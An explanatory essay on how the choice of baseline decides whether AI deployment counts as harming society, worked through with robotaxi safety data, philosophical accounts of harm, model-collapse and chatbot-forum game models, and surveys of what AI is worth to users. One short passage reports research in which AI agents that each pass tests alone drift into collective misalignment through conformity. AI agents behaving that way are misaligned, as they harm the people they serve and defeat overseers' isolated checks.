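# Choosing the baseline for judging whether AI deployment makes people better or worse off

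## Why does calling a population of AI systems harmful need a comparison?

Disputes about whether artificial intelligence makes people better or worse off are partly about facts and partly about which other situation to compare the present one with. Philosophers who write about harm call that other situation the baseline, and people often leave it unstated. Two people can agree on everything that AI systems have done to a society and still disagree about whether the systems harm it, because one compares the present to a world without AI and the other to a world with better AI.

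The robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, are a small example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. A day later, in Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), Ren Zaro Fitzgerald accepted that figure but still criticized the fleet's safety by comparing it with public transport. According to the transport researcher Todd Litman, drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Fitzgerald has other complaints, including congestion, but the two sides don't dispute any facts about safety. They differ because the IIHS compares the cars with humans driving the same miles,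 while Fitzgerald compares them with buses and trains.

The same thing can happen at the scale of a society. Call all the AI systems deployed in a society, taken together, its AI population. Let W stand for aggregate welfare, the total of how well people's lives go. Then:

welfare effect = W(actual) − W(baseline)

The AI population is harmful relative to that baseline if the result is negative and beneficial if it is positive. (Alastair Norcross holds that only such openly comparative statements are correct, but Eggleston rejects this view in *Some Acts Really Harm*.) It is hard to decide how to add lives together, for example whether a gain to a poor person should count for more than the same gain to a rich one. The comparisons that follow all use the same adding rule, whatever it is, so that only the baseline varies.

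Some philosophers deny that harm needs a comparison. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) describes their non-comparative account, on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off. This account has trouble with the case of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She has plainly lost something, but she is still very intelligent, so she is not badly off. The account is also hard to apply to a population of AI systems, because counting the people who are badly off doesn't separate the effects of the AI systems from the existing effects of illness or poverty.

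### The four baselines

The no-advanced-AI baseline is the world as it would be if nobody had advanced AI. Under this baseline, calling AI systems harmful means that people would live better in that world. Whether one person would gain by giving up AI while her competitors kept it is a separate question.

The trend baseline is a forward projection of conditions before deployment. Against this baseline, "harmful" means that people fare worse than they were on course to fare. A society can be richer than it was before AI arrived and still count as harmed if it was on course to do even better.

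The better-AI baseline is a world where AI has similar capabilities but is better designed, or where developers, users or the AI agents themselves coordinate better. Someone who uses this baseline calls a population of AI systems harmful when avoidable defects in the technology leave people worse off.

The best feasible alternative is the highest-welfare arrangement that the relevant actors could have brought about, after counting any losses from the transition. It may include different AI systems or none. Against this baseline, calling a population of AI systems harmful means that those actors could have made people better off but did not.

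Fitzgerald's buses and trains belong under this last heading, if a city could really have had them. So do the alternatives that Zipper (2026) compares with robotaxis in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*: automatic speed limiters, smaller SUVs, roundabouts, protected bike lanes, and more bus and rail service. The Argument's reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, disputes both Zipper's crash figures and his baseline. It argues that a city has to decide whether to allow Waymo, and that allowing it costs taxpayers nothing and doesn't stop anyone from building bike lanes. That seems right about the permit decision, but it doesn't settle how to judge a city's transport policy as a whole, where the bike lanes and trains were real options too.

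### Three accounts of harm

Philosophers have mostly argued about harm using cases where one event affects one person. Those cases still matter here, because each baseline has the strengths and faults of the account of harm it is based on.

Under the simplest account of harm, the temporal or historical one, something harms a person if it leaves them worse off than before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, grants that this account has one attraction, which is that nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise. His counterexample is a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor gives her a treatment that slows her decline but doesn't stop it. She is worse off than before the treatment, so the simple temporal account counts the treatment as a harm, even though it obviously helped her. Immerman argues that a good baseline should hold external factors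 constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones rather than with their own earlier condition.

A trend baseline is meant to account for changes that were already under way by projecting them forward. If loneliness was already rising before chatbots arrived, a rise afterwards is not by itself evidence against chatbots, so the comparison should be between how fast loneliness rose and how fast it was projected to rise.

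Unruh thinks that critics have dismissed the temporal account too quickly. She distinguishes suffering harm, which is being in a harmed state, from harming, which is bringing that state about. She argues that the declining patient does suffer harm, but the doctor does not harm her. Similarly, a survey showing that people are worse off than they were before AI does not establish that AI made them worse off. Unruh does concede one case against the temporal account, a patient born with a painful condition who has never been better off. Children born into a society already full of AI raise a similar difficulty, since they have no earlier life without it as a baseline.

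A second account adds a causal requirement. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before. This handles the case of the declining patient, because the disease causes her decline and the treatment does not. But the account has trouble with people who were getting better. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, imagine a boy, Bamm-Bamm, who is recovering from a long illness and will recover fully if nobody interferes. His mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic, and his well-being afterwards is exactly what it was before. She has surely harmed him, but the account implies that she has not.

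Zhou maintains that the standard objections to this account are not fatal. One reply, which Unruh uses for a similar case, is to move "before" back to the time before the illness. But then the judgment depends heavily on the date chosen. Suppose a country is recovering from a recession when AI systems arrive, and living standards then stay flat. The country is no worse off than it was just before deployment, but it is worse off than it was before the recession.

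Unruh and Zhou both analyse harm in some respect, which can occur alongside larger benefits in other respects. In Unruh's example, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury harms her, but she may be better off overall. The welfare effect, by contrast, is an overall figure. An AI population that puts some people out of work and finds treatments for others does harm in one respect, but its welfare effect could be positive or negative.

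The third account, and according to Immerman the most popular, is the counterfactual comparative account. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) formulate it in *Doing Harm* as the view that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. It handles both patients correctly, since the treated patient would have been worse off without the treatment and Bamm-Bamm would have been better off without the drug. It also fits the no-advanced-AI baseline most naturally, because the event can be the deployment of advanced AI, which we then suppose never happened for anyone. The account has well-known difficulties, including preemption, where something else would have done the damage anyway, but a different difficulty bears most on the choice among the four baselines.

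### Failing to benefit

In Ben Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker talks him into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so on the counterfactual account Batman's change of mind harms Robin. Bradley found this implausible because, in his view, Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. Failing to benefit someone, in this sense, means leaving them less well off than you could have made them, but no worse off than they would be if you were absent.

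Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts the unwelcome verdict. He argues that the Joker harms Robin a little by preventing him from getting a benefit, and that because the Joker does this through Batman's change of mind, the change of mind harms Robin too. Hanna also points out that the account does not turn every missed benefit into a harm. Suppose that Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. If he had not decided against it, he might have remained undecided, and Robin would still have had no Batmobile.

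*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) relies heavily on details of this kind. As Hanna quotes Klocksiem, people tend to speak of harm when the better outcome was close at hand and somebody had to intervene to stop it, and of a mere failure to benefit when somebody would have had to intervene to bring it about. This test is usable for AI. Removing a working safeguard shortly before release looks like harm, while never funding the research that might have produced the safeguard looks like a failure to benefit, although users may end up equally unprotected.

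Carlson and colleagues press the objection with an even closer variant. Batman owns two sets of clubs, one superb and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, and Robin's well-being rises significantly. If he hadn't, he would have given Robin the superb set. The counterfactual account therefore implies that Batman's gift harms Robin, which is hard to believe because the gift leaves Robin much better off than no gift would.

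A population of AI systems can raise people's welfare well above what it would have been without advanced AI, but still leave them worse off than a better design would have. Its welfare effect is then positive relative to the no-advanced-AI baseline and negative relative to the better-AI baseline.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) contains a formal version of the second comparison for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The baseline is the system that would maximise total welfare, and the welfare loss is that maximum minus the welfare that the trained system delivers. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the trained system is itself optimal. Individuals who would have done better under the optimal system count as harmed, while others do better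 under the trained one. But the population as a whole cannot be better off than under the baseline, however much good the trained system does, because the baseline is the maximum. The same is true when the baseline is the best feasible alternative, provided the actual arrangement was itself feasible. Against such a baseline, "harmful" means "less than the best", so nearly every system counts as harmful.

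Immerman would object to using "harm" this way. He argues that a good baseline should be neutral, with nobody in it either helping or harming the person concerned. If the baseline contains help, someone can leave a person worse off than the baseline simply by helping less. Unruh adds a practical reason to distinguish losing welfare from failing to receive a benefit, which is that people generally have a claim to compensation for the first but not the second. Still, if a better design was available, people are missing out on the difference, and that is a reason to change the design whether or not "harm" is the right word for the shortfall.

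### One system and the whole population

Everything so far would also apply to a single AI system. But the claim that one system is harmful doesn't imply that the whole population is harmful, or vice versa.

In Zipper's example, if self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers and total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), even though every trip is safer than the human-driven trip it replaces. This assumes that self-driving cars have taken over all driving. On the same assumption, with the Institute's 68% in place of 20%, total driving would have to more than triple (1 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 3.1) before crashes passed their old level. A rise in crashes is therefore possible, but the Institute's figures make it look unlikely for Waymo, at least if the new trips do not come from trains.

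Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than an average human driver would have "over the same distance" in its cities. Holding distance constant works for judging the car, but it leaves out any extra driving that the whole fleet causes.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a judgment about the population applies to every system in it. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. A good average safety record for robotaxis would not excuse that system. The Institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish the miles they drive, so nobody can work out the average for all robotaxis.

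When software agents talk to one another, the group's behavior can differ more from that of its individual members. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents which each behave acceptably alone can settle into misaligned positions through social influence, while each still passes when tested in isolation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a simpler route, in which assistants that each do a permissible piece of the work can make it easy to submit hundreds of comments or applications to an office. This was always possible but laborious. The same paper reviews several experiments with groups of agents and cautions that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

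Cases like these help explain why people often judge an AI population by its outcomes. Misalignment is usually defined by something inside a system or in its conduct. Among the definitions collected in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and Joe Carlsmith defines misalignment in terms of unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Both definitions apply only to something that has goals or objectives. A population of rival companies' models, each following different users' instructions, may have none as a whole. An auditor could still count the misaligned members, but might find none even though people fared badly, much as a traffic jam can form without any driver wanting one. How people fare can be measured either way, and W is one measure of it.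 A bad result on W does not by itself show which developer or user, if any, should have acted differently.

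## How can one AI population be both beneficial and harmful?

An AI population is beneficial on one baseline and harmful on another whenever actual welfare falls between the welfare levels of the two baselines. This is hard to check in real life because we can measure welfare only in the actual world, but in a mathematical model we can calculate it just as easily for the baselines. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a model small enough to work through by hand.

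### The collaboration game

People work in random pairs to produce something, such as a report or a class assignment, and share the benefit equally. Each person can do human work, hand their part to AI, or do nothing. Doing human work reduces a person's payoff by c_h, and using AI reduces it by a smaller amount, c_a. One person's human work gives each of the two partners b/2, and one person's AI work gives each of them a/2. Someone who does nothing loses nothing and still gets half of whatever the partner produces. Over time, people imitate those who are doing better.

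The quality of AI work depends on how many people use it:

a = b − mx

Here x is the share of people who use AI, and m is how fast quality falls as use spreads. Quality falls because of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety. If nobody used AI, its work would be exactly as good as human work.

Baumann and colleagues use b = 4.5, c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5. Without AI, two people who both work get 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 each. Someone who idles beside a working partner gets only 2.25, so everybody works. Welfare W in their model is the average payoff, which leads to the same judgments as the total as long as the population size doesn't change. So W = 2.5 without AI.

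Once AI is available, a person who switches to it from human work saves 0.5 in effort. Their work gets worse by mx, but they bear only half of that loss, because their partner bears the other half. Switching therefore benefits them as long as mx/2 is less than 0.5, or x is less than 1/m. With m = 0.4, the paper's value for weak model collapse, 1/m is 2.5. Since x can't be more than 1, everybody switches. The quality of AI work drops to 4.1, and W = 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6.

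### Four verdicts on the same outcome

Compared with a world without AI, people have gained 0.1. The AI population is beneficial on this baseline.

For the better-AI baseline, imagine a planner who has the same AI but can decide how many people use it. If nobody idles, average welfare is

W(x) = 2.5 + 0.5x − mx²

In the welfare formula 2.5 + 0.5x − mx², 2.5 is what everyone would get from human work, 0.5x is the effort that AI users save, and mx² is the quality lost when a share x of people each produce work that is worse by mx. With m = 0.4, the slope is 0.5 − 0.8x, so welfare peaks at 2.656 when x = 0.625. The actual welfare of 2.6 is 0.056 below that peak, so the same outcome is harmful when the peak is the baseline.

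The planner's optimum would not be stable on its own. The 37.5% of people who still do human work would get 2.42 each, while AI users would get 2.80, so any worker would gain by switching to AI. The workers would also be worse off than in the world without AI, unless the AI users compensated them.

The model doesn't include a number for either the trend baseline or the best feasible alternative, so both are assumed here. Suppose forecasters had projected before deployment that welfare would rise to 2.63, but they were too optimistic, and without AI it would have stayed at 2.5. The AI population then falls 0.03 short of the trend, even though people are better off than they would have been without AI.

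Suppose also that enforcing any cap on AI use, however strict, lowers welfare by 0.08 per person. The planner's optimum is then worth 2.656 − 0.08 = 2.576, less than the 2.6 from letting everyone use AI freely. Free use is therefore the best option that anyone could have brought about, and the welfare effect is zero. An alternative's feasibility depends on more than this loss, but the loss is enough to change the verdict here.

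| Baseline | W(baseline) | W(actual) − W(baseline) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 2.5 | +0.1 | Beneficial |
| Trend (stipulated forecast) | 2.63 | −0.03 | Harmful |
| Better AI (planner's optimum, no enforcement cost) | 2.656 | −0.056 | Harmful |
| Best feasible alternative (stipulated enforcement cost of 0.08) | 2.6 | 0 | Neither |

The parameters and general formulas come from Baumann and colleagues. The planner's numbers, the table, the two stipulated figures and the arithmetic in the following examples are original to this report.

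None of these verdicts is very robust. If m were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the gain over the world without AI would disappear, and if it were 0.8, everybody would still adopt AI but W would be 2.2. The verdicts also depend on the enforcement cost. If it were below 0.056, the planner's cap would be the best feasible option and free adoption would be harmful by comparison.

The better-AI baseline also depends on what is improved. The planner improves coordination but leaves the technology unchanged. If developers could instead stop quality from falling at all (m = 0), everyone would use AI and W would be 3. The actual outcome is 0.4 below that, a loss about seven times as large as the one measured against better coordination.

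### When quality falls quickly

With m = 2, the paper's value for strong model collapse, people stop benefiting from switching to AI once half of the population uses it. They also have no reason to switch back, so use settles at x = 0.5. Welfare is then 2.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 2.25, so people are worse off than they would be without AI.

AI could still have helped them a little. Welfare (W) is 2.5 when nobody uses AI. It rises to 2.531 when one person in eight does, which is now the planner's optimum (x = 0.125), then falls back to 2.5 when one in four does and keeps falling after that. An evaluation done while few people used AI would correctly find a benefit.

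People use AI beyond the best level because they bear only a quarter of the loss that switching causes. When one more person uses AI, that person's own work is worse by mx, and they share this loss equally with their partner. Their use also lowers the quality of everybody else's AI work, so the rest of the population loses another mx in total. The person who switches therefore bears mx/2 of a total loss of 2mx, which is also why use settles at exactly four times the best level.

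Baumann and colleagues prove that if a task is worth doing by hand without AI (b > 2c_h) and the population settles into a stable mixture of human work and AI use, welfare is always lower than it would be without AI. The loss is x(c_h − c_a), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the example.

In a stable mixture, human workers and AI users must get the same payoff, or else one group would grow. A human worker in the mixture does the same work with the same effort as in the world without AI, but sometimes has a partner whose AI work is worse than human work. Human workers are therefore worse off than they would be without AI, and so are AI users, because they get the same payoff.

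The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that quality falls as use rises at the point where the population settles, though the decline need not follow a straight line. Without this assumption, people would either all use AI or all avoid it, and in the simplest case, where m = 0, the paper finds that AI never lowers welfare.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that a lasting mixture of human and AI production is "a signature of welfare-reducing feedback", but this also assumes that everyone has the same costs. The conclusion seems too strong for real workplaces, where some people may keep working by hand because they find the work easy or enjoy it. Suppose that model quality never falls, that using AI costs 1.5, and that working by hand costs 1 for half of the population and 2 for the other half. The first half keeps working by hand, and the second half switches to AI. The mixture is stable,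 nobody is worse off, and average welfare is 0.25 higher than without AI.

### Does model quality really fall with use?

AI text is spreading into the material that developers train on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

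Researchers disagree about whether this makes models worse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature. They note that the most alarming early experiments deleted all the data after each round and trained the next model only on its predecessor's output, whereas real developers keep their old data. Several studies have found that when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, a model's average error does not grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, but they don't know how much or how quickly.

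Developers also have some control over m. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from each other, and finds that a model collapses if it receives data from an unstable source, but can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data comes from a stable model. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) give theoretical support for data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, but also show that they can fail. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected, so developers can avoid some AI text by choosing where to collect data.

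Meanwhile the best models have been improving. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. On Epoch AI's index for comparing models, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored almost 159 in March 2026. These gains make the most dramatic predictions of collapse look wrong. They don't show that m is zero, because m compares a model's quality with what it would have been if fewer people had used AI. More computing power and better methods could raise quality faster than synthetic data lowers it.

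In the model, welfare can fall even when AI improves. Suppose that with m = 2 a technical advance raises the quality of AI work by g at every level of use, so that a = 4.5 + g − 2x. More people then switch to AI until quality has fallen back to 3.5, where AI and human work again have equal payoffs. With g = 0, half of the population uses AI and W is 2.25. With g = 1, everybody uses it and W is 2. Further improvement then raises welfare, but the verdict reverses only after W gets back to 2.5, at g = 1.5. That is a large gain, since AI work would be a third better than human work if hardly anyone used it.

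Particular groups could also be worse off even if models remain good on average. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse mostly hurts low-resource and marginalized communities, because models lose rare data first. On present evidence, strong collapse looks unlikely for frontier models as a whole but more plausible for kinds of text that are already scarce. The theorem is best read as a warning about those kinds of text, and about any other way that heavy use of AI makes AI less valuable.

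### When only the baseline changes

In the cases so far, everybody would have worked without AI, but for some tasks nobody would. If b is 3.5 and the costs are as before, a person who works beside another worker gets 1.5 but would get 1.75 by idling, so without AI everybody ends up idle and W = 0. AI raises W to 1.6 with m = 0.4 and to 0.375 with m = 2, so it is beneficial in both cases. Baumann and colleagues find that AI is beneficial for all tasks of this kind, provided that AI work is worth its cost. Their examples include automated transcription and routine summaries, and they call some of these tasks "busy-work".

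The verdict with m = 2 depends on people being unable to cooperate without AI. If they had found a way to make everyone do their share by hand, each would have had 1.5, four times what AI gives them. So a baseline of "a world without AI" also has to specify what people would do there.

The paper's model of two tasks gives an even stranger example. People divide their time between busy-work and "poetry", a task they would happily do by hand. Habits are so strong that each person does both tasks in the same way. In this example, b is 3, m is 1.5 and using AI costs 0.7, while human work costs 1.8 for busy-work and 1 for poetry. Once busy-work takes up more than about 56% of people's time, everybody uses AI for both tasks, and W stays at 0.8 even if busy-work grows further.

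Without AI, people would do both tasks by hand until busy-work reached 62.5% of their time, and beyond that point they would do neither. W without AI therefore drops from about 1.5 just below that point to zero just above it. With AI, people use the same systems in the same way on both sides of the point, and W stays at about 0.8. The same AI population is harmful by 0.7 just below the point and beneficial by 0.8 just above it.

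Habits cause most of the harm in this example. If people could choose separately for each task, AI would be beneficial overall once busy-work took up more than about 13% of their time. Baumann and colleagues warn that judging AI one domain at a time will be misleading, because habits carry AI use from one task to another.

### Braess's paradox

Adding an option can leave everyone worse off even if the option is a good one. The best-known example is Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by either of two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then somebody builds a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. A narrow stretch never takes more than 40 minutes,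 so every driver prefers it to a wide one. All 4,000 take both narrow stretches, and each trip now takes 80 minutes.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes a similar effect in a model of a chatbot and a question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow. The effect doesn't require the chatbot's training data to get worse. The chatbot is most useful right after training and then goes out of date until the company retrains it. The forum is more useful when more people use it. In each round, people are more likely to choose whichever of the two was more useful in the previous round. The company earns money from users, pays for each training, and picks the training schedule that brings in the most revenue.

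Taitler and Ben-Porat call a training schedule socially harmful if users' total welfare over all rounds is lower than it would have been if everybody had used the forum throughout, which is the no-advanced-AI baseline. In their first example, the chatbot is worth 3 to a user right after training, and its value halves in each round without training. The forum is worth 1 if everybody uses it and nothing if nobody does. Everybody starts on the chatbot. There are 20 rounds, so a world without AI would give a total of 20.

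| Training schedule | Total welfare after 20 rounds | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 12.2 | −7.8 |
| Seven times, which maximises revenue | 29.6 | +9.6 |
| Every round, which maximises users' welfare | 57.2 | +37.2 |

If the company never retrains its chatbot, users are better off than in the forum-only world for the first six rounds and worse off from then on. By the end the chatbot is almost worthless, but about a third of users still choose it in each round, and their absence makes the forum worse for the rest. Some of this comes from the randomness that the model builds into people's choices, since a careful user would have left the chatbot by then. Retraining every four rounds would leave users slightly better off in the long run than with the forum alone, but retraining every five rounds would leave them worse off.

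The schedule that maximises revenue is beneficial in this example, so the example alone doesn't establish the paradox. To prove that a profit-seeking company can do harm, Taitler and Ben-Porat construct a different case, in which training is so expensive that a second round could never pay for itself. The company trains once, and over a long enough period users end up worse off than if the chatbot had never existed. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

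### The price of anarchy

The chatbot that maximises revenue leaves users 9.6 better off than having no chatbot, but 27.6 worse off than the best training schedule would. Computer scientists measure this kind of shortfall with the price of anarchy, which is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare that results when each party pursues its own interest. A ratio of 1 means nothing is lost. Here it is 57.2 ÷ 29.6, or about 1.9.

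Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit in their model. In their example, people always pick whichever service was more useful in the previous round. Everybody starts on the chatbot, so the forum is empty and worth nothing. Even a very outdated chatbot is worth slightly more than an empty forum, so nobody ever leaves, although everybody would be better off if they all left together. The company keeps all its users whether it retrains or not, so it never retrains. Total welfare is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which stays below 6 however many rounds pass. Training in every round would give 3 per round. The price of anarchy is therefore about 10 after 20 rounds and about 100 after 200 rounds.

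This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts only users' welfare and not the cost of training. In the case used for the proof, training once costs the company twice what it could earn from all its users over the whole period, before maintenance. Even in the milder first example, a company that trained in every round would lose money in every round. So the best schedule for users might not be feasible unless somebody paid for it, and the price of anarchy could be much lower when measured against the best feasible alternative.

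The price of anarchy also doesn't measure whether people would be better off without AI. In the collaboration game with m = 2, it is only 2.531 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.13, yet the AI population is harmful compared with no AI. In the chatbot example it is 1.9, yet the AI population is beneficial. The chatbot system loses a larger share of its potential welfare, but that potential is much higher relative to no AI.

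### Why nothing beats the best feasible option

The best feasible alternative is at least as good as any feasible world. The welfare effect measured against it can therefore be positive only if the actual world was not feasible, for example because it came about through luck that nobody could have arranged.

Adding feasible options can never improve the verdict either. A longer list still contains the old best option, so the baseline stays the same or goes up. In the collaboration game with m = 0.4, for example, people's actual welfare is 2.6 whichever other options are feasible. If the only options are free adoption and no AI, the welfare effect is zero. If somebody discovers a way to enforce the planner's cap at a cost of 0.03, the best option becomes worth 2.626 and the effect falls to −0.026. If developers could also have built AI that doesn't degrade, at no extra cost, the effect falls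 to −0.4.

Removing options has the opposite effect. With m = 2, people would be better off by 0.25 without AI. But if a ban or a cap would do more harm than good, free adoption would be the best feasible option, and its welfare effect would be zero. A welfare effect of zero therefore means that no feasible option would have been better for people, though they may still be worse off than if AI had never appeared.

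These results are consistent with Braess's paradox, where an extra option makes things worse. A planner who controls the whole outcome can ignore a bad option, so adding an option can't lower the best result the planner can reach. But when individuals choose separately, an extra option can lower the welfare they end up with. In the collaboration game with m = 2, the arrival of AI raises the best possible welfare from 2.5 to 2.531 but lowers the welfare that people actually end up with from 2.5 to 2.25.

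## Is it harmful compared with a world without advanced AI?

In the collaboration game, a world without AI is easy to describe because the model lists everything people can do in it. For a real society, someone has to supply the details, and whether AI counts as harmful can depend on which details they choose.

The answer depends on which AI systems the imagined world lacks. A world without chatbots differs much less from ours than one that also lacks the AI in search engines, translation and drug research. The answer also depends on whether the systems disappeared or never existed. If a chatbot drew people away from a forum, as in the model by Taitler and Ben-Porat, and then shut down, its users would go back to a forum that had lost many of its contributors, whereas the forum would still be busy if the chatbot had never existed. Surveys usually ask about losing AI from now on, so the responses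 include the trouble of breaking a habit as well as the value of AI.

Whether AI counts as harmful also depends on what people would do without it, as the busy-work example showed. A student without a chatbot might write her own essay, pay someone to write it, or hand in nothing.

The most important detail is how many people lose access to AI. The no-advanced-AI baseline requires taking it away from everyone at once (collective removal), but the best data on what AI is worth to people come from questions about taking it away from one person or firm while everyone else keeps it (unilateral removal).

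The two comparisons can give opposite results. In the collaboration game with m = 0.8, everybody uses AI and gets 2.2. If one person loses access, she goes back to working by hand. She gets 2.25 from her own work and 1.85 from her partner's AI work, minus 2 for her effort, which leaves 2.1. So she would pay up to 0.1 to keep AI. But if everybody lost access, everybody would get 2.5. An economist who asked people one at a time what AI was worth to them would find a benefit of 0.1 each, even though AI has made each of them 0.3 worse off.

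### What one person would lose

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 about losing access while others kept it. Each respondent was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and said whether they would accept it to give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning.

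One person's yes or no reveals little about how much they value access, but many people's answers to different offers produce a demand curve, which gives the share of users who would keep their access at each price. The area under the curve is the mean compensation users would require to give up access, which rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. The median, the amount at which half of users would give up access, was only about $11 in 2026. The paper reports the 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

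To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiply the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year

The same calculation for 2025 gives $116 billion. Economists call this total consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

The rise from $116 billion to $172 billion probably overstates the growth. The $116 billion total for 2025 uses a 48% adoption rate from February of that year, although the survey took place in July and adoption had reached 55% by August. With 55%, the 2025 total would be about $133 billion, and the growth would be 29% instead of nearly 50%.

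The total also depends heavily on a minority of users. If everyone had the median valuation, the total would be about $16 billion. Twelve percent of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation caps their valuations at that amount. At $500 each, they contribute $60 to the mean, almost half of it. If they had actually required $1,000, the mean would be $60 higher and the national total $83 billion higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore regard the cap as conservative. They also suspect that people would want more than twelve times the monthly amount to give up AI for a year.

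The figure may also be too high. The offers were hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would do for money. The respondents came from an online panel, so they may be keener on digital tools than most users.

The survey gives some idea of how much the choice of systems matters. After accounting for other differences, people who used several AI tools didn't value access more than people who used one, and valuations didn't differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the first finding may mean that the tools are close substitutes. In that case, the average user would lose little if one chatbot disappeared and much more if all of them did. Respondents may also have forgotten about the AI in search results and customer service, and so imagined a month without chatbots rather than a month without AI.

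This is a serious problem because AI doesn't affect only the people who use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out companies' profits and any effects on other people, such as changes in the rate of scientific discovery. About a fifth of their 2026 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that technology, including AI, would eliminate their job within five years. Suppose one of them is right and AI is the cause. Giving up her own chatbot for a month would not protect her job, so the threat to her job gives her no reason to ask for less money to do so. She could ask for $200 even if AI is about to cost her far more than that.

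### Why people use products they wish did not exist

Economists have measured both kinds of removal for social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, first for themselves alone and then for all participating students at their university.

The students first made a series of choices between keeping their account and taking a sum of money to leave while everyone else stayed, which narrowed each student's price to a $20 range. They then gave a price for leaving when the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to leave for money. Finally, each student chose between switching off every participant's account, including their own, and leaving things as they were. Students who preferred the mass switch-off were asked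 whether they would still prefer it if leaving things as they were came with a payment of, say, $40. Someone who turned down the $40 was in effect paying that much to get rid of the platform.

The table gives the average value of four weeks of the platform. A negative number means people would pay to have it switched off.

| Who is answering, and who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, if they alone leave | $55 | $47 |
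| Users, if the others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users, if everybody's account is switched off | −$24 | −$6 |
| Nonusers, if everybody's account is switched off | −$65 | −$39 |

*Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, puts the average for TikTok at −$43 with nonusers included.

These answers are consistent because they use different baselines. The $55 is the value of using TikTok relative to being the only person who doesn't, and the −$24 is its value relative to nobody using it. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, the average user's position is −$24 and the position of someone who leaves alone is −$24 − $55 = −$79. The average user would be better off if TikTok were switched off for everyone, but worse off if she left alone, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It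 can catch people who are fully rational and have no trouble with self-control, but it requires that other people's use of the product hurts those who go without it.

The nonusers' answers support this explanation. They already live without TikTok while others use it, and they would pay $65 on average to have it switched off, close to the $79 that the users' answers imply.

The students' explanations also fit, though less closely. Among TikTok users who said they would prefer a world without the app, 40% said they kept using it for fear of missing out, 33% mentioned addiction and 31% mentioned entertainment. For Instagram, 76% mentioned fear of missing out.

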